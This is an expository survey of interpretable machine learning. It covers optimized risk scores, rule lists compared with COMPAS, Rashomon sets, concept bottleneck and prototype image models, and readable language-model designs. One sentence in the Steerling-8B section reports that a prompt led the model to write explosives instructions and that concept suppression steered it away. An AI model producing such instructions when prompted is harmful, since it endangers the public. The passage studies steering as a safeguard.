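*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes RiskSLIM, which avoids this by searching among whole-number scores from the start. It minimizes the logistic loss, which penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it is. The user can limit the number of features and the range of points, and add other constraints. An earlier method, in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015), counted wrong yes-or-no predictions instead. Ustun and Rudin found RiskSLIM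 better suited to tasks that need accurate probabilities or more than one cut-off.

This search is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) designed *FasterRisk* to find good scoring systems within minutes on a personal computer. It first finds a short model with decimal coefficients, then collects many others that are almost as good, and converts each model's coefficients to whole numbers between −5 and 5. Multiplying the coefficients first reduces the rounding error. In the example above, multiplying by 2.5 turns each 0.4 into 1 point, and dividing the total by 2.5 restores the correct log-odds.

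Simplifying a large model by hand can also leave users with only poor cut-offs to choose from. Goel and colleagues reduced a 7,705-variable model of police searches to a score based on three facts, worth 3, 1 and 1 points, to help officers judge when a search was likely to find a weapon. Angelino and colleagues tested this score against their rule lists on the same New York records. At a cut-off of 1 point, officers would search more than 30 per cent of the people in the data, and at any higher cut-off they would find less than a quarter of the weapons. With the rule lists, they would find at least 40 per cent of the weapons by searching well under 25 per cent of the people.

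### The recidivism rule list and COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether its secrecy bought any accuracy. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. CORELS produced this list, or an equivalent one, in most of its ten training runs:

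1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

On people left out of training, the rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. This difference is too small to matter, because accuracy varied by nearly 2 points between test groups. Neither result is impressive, since a model that always predicted no new charge would be right for 54 per cent of these people. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, while the list uses age, sex and prior offences. A shorter list without sex was about as accurate.

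The comparison may slightly favor the rule lists. CORELS learned them from data on people in the same county, whereas COMPAS is a ready-made product. The researchers also had to reduce COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, counting scores of 5 and above as a yes, which discards some information. They also found no significant differences between CORELS and eight other learning methods, including random forests. But those methods used only the same few facts about each person, so the test does not show what a black box could do with richer data.

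Although the CORELS rule list is readable, it wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS did. The list does not use race. A possible reason is that it uses age and criminal history, and Black defendants in these data were younger and had an average of 4.4 recorded crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues argue that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it, but they don't claim that their lists are fair. They also warn against using the lists to make policy, because the lists predict outcomes without describing causes.

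### Many models that are almost equally good

Several quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose score is within a chosen margin ε (epsilon) of the best:

R(model) ≤ R(best model) + ε

In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.002 per leaf, suppose the 12-leaf tree has the lowest score of any tree, 0.094. With a margin of 0.02, the set includes every tree that scores up to 0.114. The 4-leaf tree scores 0.108, so it belongs to the set, and a hospital willing to accept three more errors per hundred cases for eight fewer leaves could choose it.

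Programs can now list these sets for small trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that lists the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point. Other methods are faster but may miss some trees. On the bicycle data, Babbar and colleagues cut the time needed to analyse feature importance across the set from 14,330 seconds to 194, with almost identical results. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes an approximate method that recovered more than 98 per cent of the set on average. *ArborEnum* extends exact listing to numerical features.

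Having the whole set of near-optimal small trees lets a user choose by criteria that the formula omits, such as avoiding an expensive test. But these trees are near-optimal only relative to the best small tree, so the set cannot show whether that tree is as accurate as a black box.

Semenova, Rudin and their colleagues give a reason to expect that a simple model will often be about as accurate as a complex one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that a large enough Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, is likely to contain a simple model. Models can be pictured as points, with those that make similar predictions close together. If simple models are scattered densely enough among the complex ones, any large enough region of good models will contain at least one. For example, a wavy curve often has a smoother curve nearby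 that fits the data almost as well.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds a reason to expect large sets of models that are close to the best. An outcome is noisy if people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes, as with two defendants of the same age and criminal record. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. A flexible model fits chance patterns in the training data and does worse on new cases. The analyst responds by choosing from a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are close to the best. This share is the *Rashomon ratio*. By the density argument, even simpler models will then probably do about as well.

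The argument holds only if the outcome is noisy enough, the analyst responds to overfitting by simplifying the model, and the simple class of models can closely approximate the complex one. For example, a model that asks three yes-or-no questions cannot approximate an alarm with ten switches, however noisy the alarm's output is. The amount of noise depends on what people have recorded. A new blood test that reveals which patients will recover would make the outcome less noisy, and might make a more complex model worthwhile.

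Researchers have measured parts of this chain. They have listed large Rashomon sets for trees and some other models, and have repeatedly found that different algorithms perform about equally well on the same tabular dataset. These findings fit the theory, but they don't establish that a new dataset has an accurate simple model, so an analyst has to search for one and compare it with a black box.

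### The dispute over the trade-off

Breiman, who helped create CART and invented random forests, argued in 2001 that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. DARPA's chart reflects the same view.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman judged simple models by weak examples. She thinks he considered only linear models and CART trees, and CART does not search for the best tree, so its B grade is weak evidence of what trees can do. She counts optimized trees and additive models as simple. So they partly disagree about which models count as simple, and Breiman lacked the computing power to test the ones she means.

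Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, offered a counterexample in his comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He reported that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data, and that his scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman called this an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data.

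She also argues that readability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the task. This is one researcher's account of a project without a control group, but comparing models on a fixed dataset cannot measure the benefit she describes.

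Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables with noisy outcomes, such as reoffending, loan defaults and illness. She claims that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in such problems because they cannot. That is probably too strong, because the neural network TabPFNv2 leads on small tables, and many real prediction tasks with small tables have noisy outcomes.

Images and language provide the best evidence for a trade-off, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate both. She attributes this to a lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving without fitting noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, likewise expect a trade-off when a complicated function determines the labels exactly. But clean labels alone do not produce a trade-off. Almost any method does well on MNIST,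 a clean dataset of handwritten digits.

The same reasoning predicts a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity when someone uses a simpler model to explain a finished black box. The black box computes a complicated function, and its outputs contain no noise because the same input always gives the same output. A simple copy therefore has to lose some fidelity, even on a task where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would have been as accurate as the black box.

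How noisy a prediction problem is depends on the task as well as the type of data. An X-ray usually shows clearly whether an arm is broken, but it leaves much more uncertainty about whether the patient will be alive in a year. One of DARPA's two test areas was recognizing events in video and images, where the data mostly makes the answer clear. DARPA's chart is most plausible for tasks like these, and results from tables of credit and recidivism data do little to refute it there.

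## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts or example parts

A neural network can turn each photograph into a list of facts about what it shows, which a simple model then uses to classify the photograph. The facts may be concepts that people name in advance, such as "red wing", or resemblances to parts of training photographs. Another approach changes the network's arithmetic so that its calculation for one image reduces to a set of weights that a program can display as a picture.

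### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to convert an ordinary image network into one that decides through named concepts. They resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and train each neuron to score its concept. The first part of the network turns the image into concept scores, and the second part turns the scores into a label. The model is called a bottleneck because all the information about the image has to pass through the scores. Only the training images need concept labels.

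In *joint* training, both parts learn at the same time by minimizing

total loss = label loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

The label loss measures how wrong the final answer is, and each concept loss measures how wrong one score is. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that results depend heavily on λ. In *sequential* training, the first part learns only the concepts, and the second part then learns to predict the label from the first part's scores. *Independent* training is the same, except that the second part learns from the true concept values. Only joint training lets the label loss adjust the concept scores, which can make the label more accurate but the concept scores less accurate.

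Koh and colleagues tested these models on two tasks. In the first, the model uses 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs. In the second, it uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays.

| Model | Birds: correct species | Knees: error in grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
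| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Network trained on concepts too, without a bottleneck | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because that network learned from the same concept labels. The joint bottleneck was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than that network on birds and did no worse on knees. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to grade arthritis, so the list leaves out little that matters, whereas bird species differ in many ways that the 112 bird concepts do not cover.

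### Correcting a concept

A user who sees a wrong concept score can replace it, and the second part of the model then recalculates the label. Suppose a model decides whether a bird belongs to a certain species. It scores "red wing" at 0.2, with a weight of 3, and "hooked beak" at 0.9, with a weight of −2:

0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2

The total is below zero, so the answer is no. The user can see that the wing is red and changes the first score to 1:

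1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−2) = 1.2

Editing the model's concept scores for one photograph, called an *intervention*, can change its answer for that photograph. Unlike retraining, this leaves the model's weights unchanged. It also lets people test what-if questions. For example, a radiologist can remove a bone spur from the scores and see whether the grade changes.

On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten, the independent bottleneck did best, because its second part had learned from true concept values. A joint model with a very low λ got slightly worse after corrections, because its concept scores were so far from the true concepts that the rest of the model could not use correct values properly.

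In these tests, a program rather than a person inserted the recorded concept values, so the results show what a user who makes no mistakes could achieve. The expertise needed to correct a value depends on the concept. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that a layperson can recognize a fracture on a chest X-ray, but recognizing an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some other findings require a radiologist.

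### Leakage

Concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, so the correct score for that concept is 1 for both. If the network gives one species about 0.8 and the other about 0.95, the second part of the model can use the difference to tell them apart. Someone reading the scores would see two birds with red wings and no reason for the different labels.

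One test for leakage compares predicted concepts with true ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives this formula:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true value of a concept, ĉ is the predicted score and y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label. In the example, the true value provides no information about which of the two species the bird is, but the predicted score does, so the leakage is above zero. A similar formula measures how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related check, in which each concept is predicted from the representations of unrelated ones.

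A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. An energy-based version scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested whether models use information that bypasses the concepts. They trained a simple classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. For a concept embedding model, this classifier was right 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for the full model. The model was therefore using information that its displayed scores did not contain. For a standard joint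 bottleneck, the gap was 3.6 percentage points, some of which may come from differences in how the two classifiers learned.

They also tested classifiers that received only the concept labels people had given each photograph. These identified at most 37.5 per cent of the birds. The concepts might support higher accuracy than this, because the labels contain mistakes and a network may detect shades of colour that yes-or-no labels cannot record. But the concept models were about twice as accurate, so a large part of their success needs another explanation.

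Much of it seems to come from how researchers prepare the bird data. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the photographs have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. A network that recognizes a crow can then fill in all 112 concepts correctly, even for parts of the bird that are out of sight. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority labels match the labels for the individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported therefore partly measures how well the network recognizes species.

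This also explains why rounding the scores to 0 or 1 does little good here. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design that rounds scores in this way to keep out extra information. But when each species has its own fixed list of concepts, the rounded scores can still identify the species. In the audit, rounding a standard bottleneck's scores reduced the simple classifier's accuracy only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent.

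Saralajew and colleagues found a much larger effect when the network computed each score from a patch of 33 × 33 pixels instead of being able to use the whole image. The accuracy of a simple classifier using only the scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, which is close to what the human labels support. Even then, the patch was often in the wrong place. With majority labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts usually depended on the bird's head, because the head is a good clue to the species.

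*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only the listed concepts must lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird data with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck with no deliberate leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. One with 500 extra unnamed neurons was right 73.3 per cent of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

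The leaky model also improved more when a program corrected its concepts, because training had penalized it for predicting wrong labels after corrections. Without that penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage is benign if it supplies information missing from the concept list and corrections can still change the information about each concept.

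The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Saralajew and colleagues also accept that some leakage can be useful. Corrections can help even when a concept's score doesn't respond to the relevant part of the picture. In the audit's concept embedding model, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, so a user checking the concepts would often miss the reason for the change. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, so it is better to partially explain an accurate model than an inaccurate one. That is a good reason to use the leaky model for its predictions, but a weaker reason to rely on its concepts to catch errors, because an error may lie in the 500 unnamed neurons.

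### Concepts from vision-language models

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. Annotators had to judge 312 attributes for each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, about 3.7 million judgements in total, before Koh and colleagues reduced the list to 112. Newer concept models avoid this work by using a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. A developer can write "a bird with a red wing" and use its similarity to each photograph as the concept score, without labelling any photographs.

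These scores are harder to read than probabilities. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that CLIP's raw scores run from about 10 to 30 on a scale where a perfect match would be 100. On one commonly used set of small photographs, 90 per cent of the scores fell between 11 and 19. A user who wants to mark a concept as present can't just enter 1, so the developer must choose what value counts as "present".

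Concept models of this kind still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, who cites results their own developers published in 2023 and 2024. He infers that the lists of phrases omit information in the images. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a vision-language model that covers the subject, which rules out some specialized work.

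Doing without human concept labels does not solve the leakage problem either. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which the concept scores of models trained without such labels kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after researchers deleted the part of the image that showed the concept, so the scores mostly reflected the rest of the image. The Hoeffding paper tests for another weakness by adding fake concepts, whose scores are distorted, noisy copies of real concepts' scores, and counting how often a model selects them.

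### Prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, called prototypes. It uses no named concepts, so the training photographs need only species labels.

An ordinary image network first converts the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by between 128 and 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet finds the cell closest to the prototype and converts the squared distance between them, d², into a similarity score:

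similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

With ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, the network computes 2,000 similarities. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype head and its wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two parts would add 10.9 points to that species' score.

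Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its grid descriptions and its prototypes together. Two extra penalties move each photograph's cells towards the prototypes of its own species and away from those of other species.
2. At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers that may match no real image. A *projection* step replaces it with the closest cell from any training photograph of the same species, so that the user can see a real example. Chen and colleagues prove that this leaves a confident, correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short distance.
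3. The last layer's weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Training then pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the explanation relies on what the bird resembles rather than on what it doesn't resemble.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the original network on cropped bird photographs. ProtoPNet was more accurate on two, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate on four, by up to 3.5. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes.

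The sum describes the last step exactly, but the pictures are less exact. ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of the photograph that matches a prototype. But in the deep networks it builds on, a single cell can depend on most of the image, so pixels outside the box may have affected the score. The box also doesn't show what made the two parts similar, such as colour or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) therefore adds a second explanation, which describes the prototypes.

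### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed what each neuron computes. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. This sum equals the length of the input vector x times the length of the weight vector times cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The cosine is close to 1 when the input has the same pattern as the weights. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of its weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

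output = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ)

With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the neuron responds strongly only when the input closely resembles its weights. Because training rewards a high score for the correct class, the weights come to resemble the patterns that identify that class.

For any one image, the extra factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ is just a number, so each layer simply multiplies its input by a table of weights. Multiplications in a row combine into one. If a first layer multiplies a value by 0.5 and a second by 4, together they multiply it by 2. The whole network therefore reduces to a single table W(x):

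class scores = W(x) × x

The network uses a different table of weights for each image, so it can still learn complicated patterns. For each class, the table gives a weight for every colour value of every pixel. Multiplying each colour value by its weight gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score, much as the curves of an additive model do.

A program can also display the weights as a colour picture, because Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel by its red, green and blue values and their opposites. In their examples, the weights for a class look like the object. Many ordinary networks also reduce to one linear calculation per image, but people can seldom interpret the weights.

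On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the B-cos versions of four standard networks ranged from 0.6 points more accurate to 1.9 points less accurate than the originals. Longer training closed a 1.1-point gap for one of them, but Böhle and colleagues compared it with the published original instead of training both the same way. B-cos networks took up to 60 per cent more computing time.

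The researchers tested the explanations by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right photograph. B-cos explanations scored nearly perfectly and beat every post-hoc method tested on the same networks. But the grids contained only photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, so the test does not show whether the explanations would help someone notice a mistake. The explanations did help the researchers find neurons that responded to watermarks, which could mislead a network if they appear only on certain classes of photograph. *COMIX* (2025) draws on B-cos networks to explain predictions using prototypes.

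### Whether people can use these explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four visual explanation methods on 950 people recruited online, with 50 in each of 19 studies. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether a prototype is present. Grad-CAM and BagNet use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that count towards a prediction. Grad-CAM adds a heatmap to an ordinary network, and BagNet predicts by adding up evidence from small patches of the image.

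Most participants could not identify birds, and the researchers hid the species names so people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was right.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer chosen from four, when the model was correct |
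|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet helped them most in telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they accepted the right ones only about 20 points more often. When people could compare four answers, Grad-CAM did best, but only if the model was correct. When it was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the right answer 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The researchers did not test the prototype methods on wrong predictions in this task.

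Participants valued the explanations even though these had done little to help them find errors. Before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be more accurate, by an average of 6.2 per cent for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 per cent for high-risk uses such as driving.

The study compared people's answers with chance, not with those of people who saw no explanation, so it does not measure what an explanation adds to someone's own judgement. Kim and colleagues also simplified the prototype methods because the originals were too complicated for participants. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding ProtoPNet's similarity values and for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. Showing those values might have helped participants, but only if the network's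 measure of similarity matched their own.

Kim and colleagues found little sign that the networks' similarity scores matched people's judgments. The correlation between people's ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. A network can give two image parts a high similarity score because of a pattern people do not notice. "This looks like that" then fails as an explanation, even though the network did use the match.

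Later designs have mostly tried to make the network match the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues describe some that add a penalty during training when a prototype responds in the wrong place, and others that first divide the image into parts. These methods encourage matches in the right place but don't guarantee them. Computing each score from a small patch guarantees where the evidence comes from, but the audit's results for bird heads show that the patch can still be the wrong one. Even when the network correctly matches a wing to a wing, the two may look quite different to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype methods, shows a ProtoTree example with similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 for parts that people may find dissimilar, and describes this mismatch as unresolved.

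## Language models with readable internals or checkable reasoning

Concept models seem easier to apply to text than to photographs. People already write words such as "overpriced" in restaurant reviews, so what a network learns for that concept is less likely to differ from what its users mean by it. Language models can also write out their reasoning, and developers can train them to do so in a form that people can check. This doesn't change the network's structure, whereas adding a concept layer or using fewer connections does.

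### Concept bottlenecks that classify text

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts to existing language models. Their simpler version sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. They build it in five steps:

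1. ChatGPT lists concepts that are typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A small language model turns every concept and every text into a list of numbers. The similarity between the two lists becomes the text's score for that concept.
3. A program corrects the scores. It sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept under a different class from the text's own.
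4. The main language model and a new layer, with one neuron per concept, learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A last layer learns to predict the class from a weighted sum of the concept neurons.

The second step makes the method practical. The largest task has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, so asking a large language model about every text-concept pair would take about 267 million queries. Computing the similarities instead took less than two hours.

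Sun and colleagues compared the result with RoBERTa, the language model they had started from, after ordinary training on the same tasks.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

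The bottleneck never lost more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and it gained slightly on two tasks. But on three of the four tasks, about 4 to 5 points depend on step 3, which uses the correct class to adjust the concept scores. If a negative review praises the food, step 3 sets the training target for "amazing flavors" to zero. To reproduce such targets, the network has to recognize the class and then fill in the concepts that belong to it. The bird data had the same problem after Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts. Some of the accuracy that step 3 adds may therefore come from leakage.

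The neurons still respond to a review's content. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, 2,726 test predictions changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model found complaints about price in 79 per cent of those reviews. In one, a customer praised the lobster tails but objected to the bill. With "overpriced" off, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" determined the prediction. The 79 per cent would be stronger evidence if compared with the share of all negative reviews that complain about price.

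Paid workers also rated how well the texts that most activated each neuron fitted its name. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier kind of text bottleneck. But some names fitted only loosely. One of the texts that most activated "clever and unexpected humor" was a complaint about a film that relies on kicks and spitting for its laughs, so the neuron may respond to any mention of humour. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier concept lists for mixing topics with styles of language, and uses single adjectives instead because people can verify them more easily.

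### Concept bottlenecks that write text

No list of concepts covers everything a model needs to predict text token by token, so Sun and colleagues placed a set of unnamed neurons beside the named ones. The danger is that the last layer relies only on the unnamed neurons, which would leave the named ones with no influence on the text.

To keep information about the concept out of the unnamed neurons, the developers train a small classifier to predict the concept from those neurons alone. They also adjust the neurons during training until the classifier can do no better than spread its predictions evenly across the possible answers. Information about the concept then has to pass through the named neurons. The developers discard the classifier after training.

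To test whether the named neurons control the text, the researchers set one to a high value and the others to zero, then had the model generate text. For example, a high value for "sport" should produce sports news. The text matched the chosen topic in 85 per cent of the news texts, compared with 52 per cent for a model trained without the contest. On the encyclopedia task, which has 14 topics, the contest raised the success rate from 21 to 76 per cent.

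The concept model's text tends to be less natural than an ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues measured this by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain another language model's predictions are for each next token. A perplexity of 13 means that the predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. For Yelp reviews, the concept model's text had a perplexity of 13.0, against 6.6 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. It was also higher for news and film reviews, but lower for encyclopedia entries. Sun and colleagues consider the two models similar, because the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500. This comparison is a reasonable check of fluency, but it provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning, which they did not test.

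These models also have very few named neurons. The researchers used the classes of each dataset as its concepts, so the news model had four. A user can tell from those four that the model is writing about sport, but the unnamed neurons determine the team, score and wording.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has tried to build this kind of interpretability into a larger model from the start. *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The company claims that it can trace any token the model writes to the preceding text, to concepts that people understand and to the training data. According to *Steerling-8B Demo*, the model splits its internal state into known and unknown concepts, much like the named and unnamed neurons in Sun and colleagues' model. It writes by filling in blanks, starting where it is most certain, instead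 of always working from left to right.

Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts, because those models differ in other ways too. A direct test would compare the model with the same network trained on the same data without the concepts. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims that capability and interpretability both improved as training compute increased a thousandfold. If independent researchers confirm this, it would be strong evidence against a necessary trade-off between the two in language, where Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate.

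A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its output. Changing a concept and observing the output tests this. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs describes a prompt that had led the model to write instructions for explosives, and reports that suppressing the concepts behind the answer steered the model away from giving those instructions. If so, those concepts do affect the output. However, the model's unknown concepts may matter more than the listed ones.

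### Transformers with most weights at zero

A concept layer makes only the last step readable, and the network that computes the concept scores remains opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make every step readable in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to many others. A common hypothesis, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Gao and colleagues made superposition harder by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand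 remained in the sparsest models.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a *circuit*, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons or channels that each carry one number between layers, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes.

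One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing one must match the opening one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
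2. A later layer uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer copies information from one token to another. It uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text.

Suppose a line of code contains a double quotation mark followed by the word "hello". The first number is high only at the quotation mark, so attention copies from there. The copied number is positive, so the model predicts a double mark. If the text began with a single mark, the copied number would be negative and the model would predict a single mark.

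For this task and the other 19, the circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuits and left the rest of the network in place, performance on the tasks collapsed. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least by this test. The researchers caution that freezing parts of the network at their average values is an imperfect measure of fidelity.

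Predicting mistakes that nobody has seen yet is a better test of understanding. Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The model averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly closes only one.

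Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and long lists did cause it in the complete model, as well as in ordinary models of similar ability. Placing stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. DARPA wanted its operators to have this kind of knowledge, which shows where a system will fail in conditions that its designers never tried. But the researchers spent about a day on each circuit to get it, and they chose the tasks because the circuits looked simple.

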